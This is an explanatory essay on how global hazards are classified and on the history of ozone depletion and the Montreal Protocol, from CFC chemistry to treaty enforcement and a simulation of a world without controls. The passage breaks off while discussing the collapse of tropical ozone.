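# Ozone depletion, smallpox and climate change as precedents for managing global risks, and what they imply for AI governance

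## What is a global hazard, and when is it existential?

A global hazard is a source of harm that can reach people in every part of the world, wherever it starts. Societies have tried to deal with ozone depletion, smallpox and climate change together, with results ranging from complete success (smallpox) to a problem that is still growing (climate change). People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now look to such cases for precedents. In 2023, many leading technologists signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Whether the older hazards are good precedents depends partly on how bad they were.

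The ozone layer is a thin spread of gas in the stratosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, would destroy the layer. In 1985 British researchers reported a deep seasonal hole in it over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to phase them out. Every country has joined the protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

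Smallpox was a viral disease that killed about three in ten people who caught its severe form. It killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated, meaning that its natural transmission had permanently ended worldwide.

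Climate change is still unresolved. People warm the planet mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992 and, in the Paris Agreement of 2015, set a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C. Greenhouse gas emissions were still rising thirty years after the first treaty (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Climate Endgame*).

### Catastrophic and existential

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. The term "existential risk" covers only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

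The narrower idea, existential risk, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (one person, a group or everybody) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed thinning of the ozone layer and moderate global warming as global but endurable, and listed smallpox among disasters that were "mere ripples" in the long history of the species. Runaway warming, however, is on the list of ways humanity might die out. Climate change can therefore be endurable or existential, depending on which outcome is being classified.

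The definitions differ on when the collapse of civilisation is existential. A disaster might destroy industrial civilisation everywhere but leave some millions of survivors. By Bostrom's 2002 definition, this is existential only if the collapse is permanent. If the survivors' descendants rebuild, even after centuries, the disaster was endurable. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept that test and added something like a burden of proof. Since one might expect people to rebuild eventually, anybody who calls a collapse existential must explain why they would not. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, also requires a "truly unrecoverable collapse" and excludes "new dark ages". But Ord's fuller wording, which the essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, is a little looser, since it includes a collapse that leaves "some remote chance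 of recovery". If people did rebuild after such a collapse, it would still count as an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but not by Bostrom's.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that if a catastrophe is existential only when the loss is permanent, nobody can be sure in advance which events would qualify, and people living just after one could not be sure either. One solution is to judge events by how much they reduce the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by how likely each is. If people had a nine in ten chance of rebuilding fully after a collapse, and failing to rebuild would destroy nearly all of the future's value, the collapse would reduce expected value by about a tenth. That is probably too little to make the collapse an existential catastrophe in itself, but it does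 carry a 10 per cent risk of one.

### A scale with three grades

Researchers have not agreed on how much harm makes a catastrophe global. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations' disaster risk office, lists several proposed thresholds. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, which today would be more than 800 million people. Kemp and colleagues set it at a quarter, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, to single out unprecedented losses.

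The choice of threshold greatly affects which disasters qualify. Covid-19 killed 7 million people by the usual count and perhaps 20 million in all, so it may pass the 10-million mark, but it falls far short of a tenth of humanity. Even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 5.4 per cent of the world's population, is below a tenth. Among well-documented disasters, only the Black Death clearly reached that level. Sundaram and Mani give estimates of more than half the world's population, while *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) gives 17 to 45 per cent. If the higher figures are right, there is a precedent for losing even a quarter of humanity.

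Hazards like these can be compared using three grades. A *serious* hazard does great harm in many countries and may kill many millions, but most of the world's institutions keep working. A *catastrophic* hazard kills about a tenth of humanity, or does comparable damage to food supply and government, but people can still recover. An *existential* hazard ends in extinction or in a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential catastrophes are strictly also global catastrophes, but the middle grade covers only those that are not existential. Even World War II, which killed 2 to 4 per cent of the world's population by Beckstead's figures, would be in the lowest grade.

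The simplest way to classify a hazard is by how many people it would kill. Whether the survivors could rebuild is much harder to estimate, but it does more to distinguish existential hazards from catastrophic ones. Beckstead thinks recovery is significantly more likely than not, even after hundreds of millions of deaths. But economic historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say with much confidence what would cause another. In 2002, Bostrom also worried that rebuilding might be harder because people have already extracted the most accessible coal, oil and ores, although surviving books and records might make up for that.

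A hazard's speed also matters. A slow harm gives people time to act, but it can become irreversible long before it hurts anybody. Ord therefore dates a slow catastrophe by its point of no return. If emissions in this century made a disaster in a later century unavoidable, he would date the catastrophe to this century.

How bad a hazard becomes also depends on whether people notice the harm and stop it. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to wipe out humanity, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and people's ability to learn about the threat and respond would also have to fail. Sundaram and Mani take an example from Avin and colleagues, in which an asteroid becomes a global catastrophe because nobody can deflect it, a dust cloud spreads the damage worldwide, and food production fails for lack of sunlight. Solving any one of these problems might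 prevent the worst of the harm.

### Harm done, harm expected and harm nobody could rule out

Arguments about past hazards often confuse the harm that occurred, the harm to expect if nobody had acted, and the worst harm that nobody could rule out at the time. The ozone damage that occurred was mostly a seasonal hole over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. Scientists came to expect much worse from unchecked CFC use, and early on they could not be sure how severe the damage could become.

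A worst case can be worth worrying about even if it later proves impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to act on the knowledge they have at the time.

How much weight should a remote worst case get? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Write D for the disaster and S for the calculation being sound. Then:

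P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S)

Suppose a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If it does, the probability of the disaster is one in a hundred. The possibility of a mistake then adds ten in a million to the risk, which is nearly all of the total. This estimate is weak because the one in a hundred is a guess, and a high enough guess can make almost any hazard look alarming.

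Climate researchers have a similar disagreement about worst cases. Kemp and colleagues want far more study of them because they think the stakes are too high to leave them out. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study them, but argue that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, already overemphasise catastrophic scenarios. Evidence that a mild outcome is likely does not rule out a terrible one, though the terrible one may still be very unlikely.

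### What it means to contain a hazard

Containing a hazard means reducing it to a tolerable level and keeping it there. Showing that an action helped contain a hazard requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without that action. A falling death toll is not enough evidence, because it might have fallen anyway. The action's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

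The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The situation in 1974 is the wrong baseline for the Montreal Protocol, because the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before the treaty. Smallpox had stopped spreading in Europe and North America before the WHO stepped up its campaign, so the campaign did not stop it there. Greenhouse gas emissions have risen, but they might have risen faster without any climate policy, in which case the policy did some good without containing the hazard.

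Counterfactuals help to distinguish containment from luck. Ord describes how US warships tried to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Its captain, who could not tell whether war had already begun, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, the consent of those two officers would have been enough. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. No nuclear war took place, but a well-designed system of safeguards would have led to the same outcome, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the risk was contained.

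Judging a precedent also requires establishing how severe the harm would have been without intervention. A treaty that prevented a serious harm is good evidence that governments can prevent serious harms, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent existential ones.

### Is "existential" a useful category?

Some researchers would rather not use the category "existential" at all. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous", because what counts as losing humanity's potential depends on what people ought to value. They prefer to use extinction, societal collapse and shares of the population lost. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) goes further and argues that the definition rests on ethical assumptions most people do not hold: utilitarian ones, "transhumanist" ones about remaking human beings through technology, and "longtermist" ones about the weight of the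 far future. Bostrom's 2013 classification gives this argument some support. It counts humanity surviving for ages without coming close to the limits of technology as an existential catastrophe, and many people would not see that as a tragedy.

The meaning of "existential" also depends on who uses it. In *The existential risk space of climate change*, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) found that the public uses the word for climate risks that scientists grade as high or very high. They propose always asking whose existence is at stake, since rising seas can end an island state without threatening humanity as a whole.

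Another, practical complaint is that hazards not classed as existential may lose money and attention. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2022 estimate, which Mani co-authored, that the chance of a civilisation-threatening volcanic eruption this century may be as high as one in six. They contrast it with Ord's figure of one in 10,000, but that is the chance that such an eruption causes an existential catastrophe, not the chance of the eruption itself. Still, a minister who saw only Ord's figure might well conclude that preparing for eruptions is not urgent.

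*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that some writers on AI use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposes using "existential" only for extinction. That would be simpler, but Greaves objects to defining the term by extinction because it leaves out a permanent worldwide tyranny, or a remnant of humanity that never rebuilds, and those might be about as bad.

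The main reply to the critics is that people with limited money and attention have to draw a line somewhere, and that this one marks a real difference. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because extinction also removes all the generations that would have followed. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. From this he draws a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the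 probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. The calculation holds only if possible future lives count as much as present ones, which is one of the things the critics dispute.

Not everyone who takes the far future seriously accepts the rule. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against making existential risk the sole priority, because many actions can change the long-term future in other ways. Beckstead, writing for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, reached a compromise by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a disaster that kills hundreds of millions is a hundred times as likely as one that kills everybody, and that civilisation fails to recover from one in a hundred such disasters. The two risks then threaten humanity's long-term prospects equally, so there is no clear case for working only on extinction. Beckstead thought the two risks were in fact roughly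 comparable for pandemics, nuclear war and most other hazards. The possible exception was advanced AI, where extinction might not be so much less likely than a lesser catastrophe.

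## How was ozone depletion discovered, and how did the Montreal Protocol stop it?

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors found a safer replacement, a CFC that did not burn and was harmless in ordinary use. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foams, and to clean circuit boards. By 1974 factories were making close to a million tonnes of CFCs a year, and nearly all of it eventually leaked into the air.

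### How CFCs destroy ozone

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms (O₃), while ordinary oxygen has two (O₂). About 90 per cent of the atmosphere's ozone is in the stratosphere, as Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues (2026) note in *Stratospheric Ozone*. The stratosphere is roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. Ultraviolet light there splits ordinary oxygen into single atoms, each of which can join an O₂ molecule to make ozone. Other reactions remove ozone about as fast as sunlight makes it, so the total stays roughly steady unless something speeds up the losses.

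Most of the reactive gases people release never reach the stratosphere, because they dissolve in rain or react with other chemicals in the lower air. CFCs hardly do either, so the stability that made them safe to use in kitchens also lets them last until winds carry them into the stratosphere. CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant, survives in the atmosphere for more than a century, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. High in the stratosphere, energetic ultraviolet light that the ozone layer keeps from the air below breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.

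The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A free oxygen atom, which could otherwise have formed new ozone, then pulls that oxygen atom off the chlorine. The chlorine is unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so it acts as a catalyst. By a common estimate, one chlorine atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules before it drifts back down and rain removes it. A few chlorine atoms per billion molecules of air can therefore thin the whole ozone layer.

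At any time, most of the chlorine is outside this cycle, bound in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). For this reason, and because they had not accounted for clouds, scientists in the 1970s expected ozone to decline gradually, mostly around 40 kilometres up.

In the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps a mass of air over the continent, in darkness. When that air cools below about −78 °C, thin clouds form in it, and the two harmless compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles:

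HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, leaving fewer nitrogen compounds in the air to tie up the chlorine again. Chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up until the sun returns around September, when even weak sunlight can split it into single atoms. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at that height and season, so the second step of the basic cycle is slow. But there is now so much chlorine monoxide (ClO) that its molecules pair up, and sunlight breaks the pairs and frees the chlorine without needing free oxygen atoms. Bromine, which comes largely from fire-extinguisher gases called halons, speeds up the destruction. Within weeks nearly all the ozone between about 14 and 20 kilometres is gone. The hole fills in when the vortex breaks up in late spring.

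The same chemicals are present over the Arctic, but mountains and coastlines disturb the northern winds, so the Arctic vortex is usually warmer and breaks up sooner than the Antarctic one. The worst ozone loss therefore occurs over Antarctica, far from most of the factories and consumers that caused it.

### From a calculation to a treaty

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and found roughly as much as industry had ever released. He saw no danger in this, but Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the gases would end up. He gave the problem to a new researcher, Mario Molina. Their paper, published in *Nature* in June 1974, used laboratory chemistry and production figures to conclude that CFCs should deplete ozone, though it contained no measurement of ozone loss.

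Americans began to give up spray cans before any law required it. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, and Oregon passed the first state ban the same year. A federal ban followed in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada brought in similar rules. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from an institute that campaigns for such treaties, partly credits citizens and company leaders with protecting the ozone layer. That seems fair for spray cans, although they were also the easiest use of CFCs to replace, because pumps, roll-ons and other propellants were cheap. CFC use in refrigeration, foams and cleaning kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world output was rising again.

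Meanwhile the scientific case seemed to be getting weaker. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. The academy lowered its estimate as chemists measured the reactions more accurately, and by 1984 it was 2 to 4 per cent.

International talks made little progress. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans. The European Community, whose factories were running well below capacity, wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was in effect proposing what it had already done at home. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets goals and institutions and leaves binding limits to later protocols. Governments promised to do research and share data,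 but not to reduce CFC production.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in *Nature*. The survey had measured ozone at its Halley base since 1957 with a hand-operated instrument. Average October ozone there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200, and nobody had predicted anything like it. (A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.)

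Richard McPeters, who led the ozone data team at NASA, has said that its satellite software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, because nobody had reliably reported one so low, but did not delete the data. His account contradicts a popular story that the satellite had seen the hole years earlier and the software threw the readings away as errors. In 1984 the team noticed a jump in flagged readings from October 1983. A ground station at the South Pole had reported normal ozone for the same period, in figures later found to be wrong, but the team concluded that the low values were real and submitted a paper for a conference in the summer of 1985. The British paper came out first. The flags may have kept NASA from discovering the hole first, but the satellite maps soon proved that it covered the whole continent.

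### How much was still uncertain in 1987

The ozone hole made the subject urgent, but in 1987 scientists still disagreed about its cause. Susan Solomon and colleagues had proposed in 1986 that reactions on polar clouds were releasing chlorine. Other researchers thought that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that the active sun of around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen compounds. In August and September 1987, instruments on a research aircraft flown into the hole showed that ozone fell sharply just where chlorine monoxide rose. This was close to proof, but governments had already signed the protocol about two weeks before the scientists announced it.

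When the Montreal Protocol was negotiated, nobody had firmly established that ozone was declining outside Antarctica. A panel organised by NASA reported such a decline in March 1988. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately not discussed the hole because nobody could yet explain it. It probably influenced them anyway, given the publicity, but the formal case for the treaty rested on models of slow worldwide loss, whose predictions had changed several times in a decade.

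The United States entered the talks seeking cuts of up to 95 per cent, even though its own cabinet was divided. The European Community, home to several large exporters, wanted little more than a freeze. They compromised on a 50 per cent cut. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer.

### How the treaty works

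The protocol came into force in 1989. It first required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80 per cent of those levels from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. It also froze consumption of three halons from 1992. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which made the treaty practical because a government can count what leaves a few factories and crosses its borders much more easily than what leaks from millions of refrigerators. It also weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a country could cut whichever CFCs were easiest to give up.

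These limits were too weak, because CFCs last so long that halving production would have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the stratosphere without stopping it. The treaty worked because members could easily tighten it. They can use an "adjustment" to speed up the cuts for a chemical that the protocol already covers, and it binds all members after about six months without new ratification. The rules allow a two-thirds vote on adjustments if consensus fails, though members have always agreed. Adding a new chemical takes an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it.

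| Year and place | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Industrialised countries to halve CFC use by 1998 |
| 1990, London | CFC phase-out by 2000; controls on more chemicals; a fund for developing countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | CFC phase-out in industrialised countries brought forward to 1996; controls on HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs) and methyl bromide |
| 2007, Montreal | Earlier phase-out of HCFCs |
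| 2016, Kigali | Cuts in HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later bans covered exports and products such as refrigerators.

Poorer countries needed a different arrangement. They used only a small part of the world's CFCs in 1987, but China and India expected hundreds of millions of families to buy refrigerators. Article 5 of the protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a ten-year delay. That did not satisfy China and India, which joined only after the London meeting of 1990 had created the Multilateral Fund. The fund pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, including the cost of converting refrigerator factories. According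 to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, an executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies, the World Bank and individual donor countries carry out the projects. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported that members agreed in November 2026 on 695 million dollars for 2027 to 2029, including 335 million left unspent from earlier years.

Three expert panels advise the members: one on the science, one on the effects of ozone loss, and one on technology and economics. The panels must report at least every four years. About 230 scientists from 30 countries worked on the 2022 scientific assessment, and 74 people met in Geneva to approve its summary line by line. The technology panel may have been more important than it sounds, because it brought in engineers from companies that used CFCs, who could tell governments which uses industry could already give up. In his history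 *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives these assessments much of the credit for the speed of the later cuts.

Countries that miss a target go before a committee that first tries to help. The first big test came in 1995, when Russia and several of its neighbours admitted they could not meet the CFC deadline. The protocol's members let Russia phase out more slowly under supervision, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

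### DuPont changes its mind

DuPont, the American company that sold CFCs under the name Freon, made about a quarter of the world's supply. After Molina and Rowland's paper, it defended the product and called the ozone theory unproven, but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a hazard to health. The company looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but had largely given up the search by the early 1980s. The substitutes would have cost more, and without regulation nobody had a reason to buy them. In 1980, American producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose further limits.

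The industry's position shifted in 1986, when the alliance and then DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs. DuPont also said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. This still fell far short of supporting a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three US senators' request that the company keep its old promise, saying the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the NASA panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

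Some writers see this as a commercial calculation. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, competition kept their price low, and a worldwide phase-out would create demand for more expensive chemicals that DuPont was well placed to make. The company had also seen Americans give up spray cans while foreign competitors carried on, so a global rule suited it better than a national one. These motives help to explain why DuPont endorsed limits in 1986, but not why it refused the senators early in March 1988 and gave way less than three weeks later. The obvious reason for that reversal is the new evidence. Contrary to the more cynical accounts, DuPont had no finished substitute when it endorsed limits, and most of the development work came after regulation was in prospect.

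The firms that used CFCs often moved faster than the firms that made them. Electronics companies had thought CFC-113 essential for cleaning circuit boards. Within a few years many had switched to water or citrus-based solvents, or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The Canadian company Northern Telecom had stopped using CFC solvents by early 1992.

### The substitutes and the Kigali Amendment

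The chemical industry's replacements came in two waves. HCFCs break down mostly in the lower atmosphere, so less of their chlorine reaches the stratosphere, and the treaty allowed them as a stopgap. HFCs contain no chlorine, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mainly because countries were replacing older chemicals and buying more cooling equipment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

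In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the Montreal Protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to an amendment that cuts HFCs. Industrialised countries must reduce them by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to make an 80 per cent cut, and a group of hot countries that includes India has until 2047 to reach 85 per cent. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 members had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the cuts will avoid 0.1 °C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5 °C by 2100.

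### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 the treaty had banned CFC production everywhere except for a few uses, and governments were reporting almost none. The concentration in the air of CFC-11, once the main gas for blowing insulating foam, should have been falling steadily as old foam released the last of it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The simplest explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, which probably meant that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

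The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers in China, and many of them admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the rise in CFC-11 emissions using instruments in South Korea and Japan, which pick up polluted air blowing off the mainland. About 40 to 60 percent of the extra emissions came from eastern China, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. Between 2018 and 2019 world emissions of CFC-11 fell by about a quarter, to roughly their level before the rise.

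Enforcement went better than detection in this case. A large country corrected a violation soon after scientists made it public, and no sanctions were needed. But the violation had lasted about five years before anybody reported it. The treaty's system of national reports did not reveal it, and scientists could locate the source only because two stations happened to be downwind. The 2022 assessment warns that gaps in regional monitoring mean scientists could not trace such emissions in many parts of the world. It also finds the measurements too uncertain to settle whether all the unexpected CFC-11 emissions have stopped.

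### The ozone layer in 2026

The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. Since about 2000, the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow because the chemicals last so long.

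Ozone itself fell worldwide until the mid-1990s and has risen slightly since about 2000, as Steinbrecht and colleagues describe. The 2022 assessment found clear recovery in the upper stratosphere and over Antarctica. It reported low confidence that the total amount of ozone overhead was rising elsewhere. In the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, instruments did not detect even the small recovery that models predict, and scientists had not explained why. The treaty has clearly stopped the decline, but it is less certain how much the ozone layer has recovered over the places where most people live.

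The Antarctic hole also varies a lot from year to year. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tonnes for 1990 to 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) reported that it averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the size of the United States.

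Chlorine levels can hardly have changed between the two years, but the weather did. The large-scale waves of air that usually rise from below and disturb the polar vortex were especially weak in August and September 2026, so the vortex stayed strong and unusually wide, and a larger area was cold enough for the clouds to form. The hole was wide but not exceptionally deep, and some holes 10 or 20 years ago lost more ozone. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. A single season is therefore poor evidence for or against recovery.

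Scientists need decades of unbroken measurements to see a slow trend through such large swings, and these measurements are at risk. In September 2026 WMO warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the long-term recovery as the monitoring network shrinks (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Several of the satellite instruments that measure chlorine and other gases at different heights were already close to retirement in 2022. The treaty's members discussed new ground stations, particularly for the global South, at their meeting in November 2026, but they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. At the same meeting they were still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for.

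### A leak in the rules

The protocol has always exempted feedstocks, the controlled chemicals that factories turn into something else. This made sense at the time because a chemical that a factory consumes never reaches the air, and in the 1990s the technology panel estimated that well-run plants lost only about 0.5 per cent of their feedstock. The panel also expected feedstock use to shrink, because carbon tetrachloride, one of the most important feedstocks, was mainly used to make CFCs.

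Both assumptions have proved wrong, as Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Industry now uses these chemicals to make non-stick coatings, a plastic in electric car batteries, and the newest refrigerants, which are replacing HFCs. Leakage is also much higher than the panel assumed. Comparing emissions inferred from air measurements with the production that countries report suggests that 2 to 4 per cent is lost. Adding up the estimated losses at each stage gives 3.6 per cent: 2.5 per cent in manufacture, 0.5 per cent in distribution, and 0.6 per cent when the factory converts the feedstock into the final product. The figure for carbon tetrachloride is 4.3 per cent.

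Reimann and colleagues then projected emissions to 2100. They measured recovery by the combined amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the mid-latitudes (between the tropics and the polar regions), weighting each element by how much ozone it destroys. If plants leaked only 0.5 per cent, this amount would return to its 1980 level in 2066. At present leakage rates it would return in 2073, and plausible changes in the assumptions give dates from 2072 to 2077. If feedstock production kept growing at the past decade's rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. A seven-year delay is modest for a recovery that takes most of a century, and better-run plants could avoid most of it. But the treaty sets no limit on these emissions, and in 1990 its members only urged one another to keep them low.

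Reimann and colleagues' dates of 2066 and 2073 are for the chemicals that destroy ozone, so they don't contradict the 2022 assessment, whose dates are for ozone itself. The assessment expects ozone to recover by about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic. (The shared date of 2066 is a coincidence.) Ozone can return to its 1980 level while there is still more chlorine in the atmosphere than in 1980, because greenhouse gases also affect ozone. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Carbon dioxide and methane together should eventually raise worldwide ozone above its natural level of the 1960s, although nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas, lowers it. Part of the early recovery expected around 2040 will therefore be a side effect of climate change, and the extra chlorine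 from feedstocks will still keep ozone lower than it would otherwise be.

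## How bad would ozone loss have become without the treaty?

Scientists have simulated what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, a scenario they call "the world avoided". The best-known study, *What would have happened to the ozone layer …?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), used a computer model to simulate the atmosphere from 1974 to 2065 with no limits on ozone-depleting substances.

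### A simulated world without controls

The model divides the atmosphere into boxes, up to a height of 80 kilometres, and calculates the chemistry, temperature and winds in each. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing it changes the temperature and winds, which change how fast chlorine destroys the remaining ozone. The model that Michael Prather and colleagues used to study the same question in 1996 could not represent this feedback. They stopped it once a tenth of the ozone had gone, because they could no longer assume that the winds would stay the same.

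Newman and colleagues supposed that nobody had warned about CFCs in 1974, and that production of CFCs and related gases then grew by 3 per cent a year. That looks cautious, since CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17 per cent a year until then. But even slow growth adds up over 91 years:

1.03<sup>91</sup> ≈ 14.7

In this scenario, production in 2065 would be about fifteen times the 1974 level. For CFCs alone, that is roughly 14 million tonnes a year, or 1.4 kilograms for each of ten billion people. The average American used nearly that much in the mid-1980s, so the projected use is high but not absurd.

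| Year | What happens in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 per cent of the world's ozone has gone (compared with 1980), and the Arctic has an ozone hole too |
| About 2030 | The Antarctic hole lasts all year |
| Just before 2040 | The world average falls below 220 Dobson units, the level that usually marks the edge of the Antarctic hole |
| 2053–2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing |
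| 2065 | 67 per cent of the world's ozone has gone |

People would have noticed the change in sunlight. The UV index measures how strongly the sun burns skin, and 11 or more counts as extreme. At noon in a northern mid-latitude summer, the simulated index comes close to 15 by 2040 and passes 30 by 2065. Sunburning radiation there more than doubles by 2060. Pale skin that used to burn in about 15 minutes would burn in about five. Radiation that damages DNA increases even more, by about 550 per cent between 1980 and 2065, because ozone is best at blocking the shortest and most harmful wavelengths.

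In the model, total ozone falls roughly in proportion to the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. The loss speeds up after 2040 mainly because the gases build up faster. A growth rate lower than the assumed 3 per cent would therefore only delay each stage of the damage.

### Why ozone over the tropics collapses

The tropics are an exception to this steady decline. About 20 kilometres above the equator, ozone falls slowly until the early 2050s and then almost disappears within six years.

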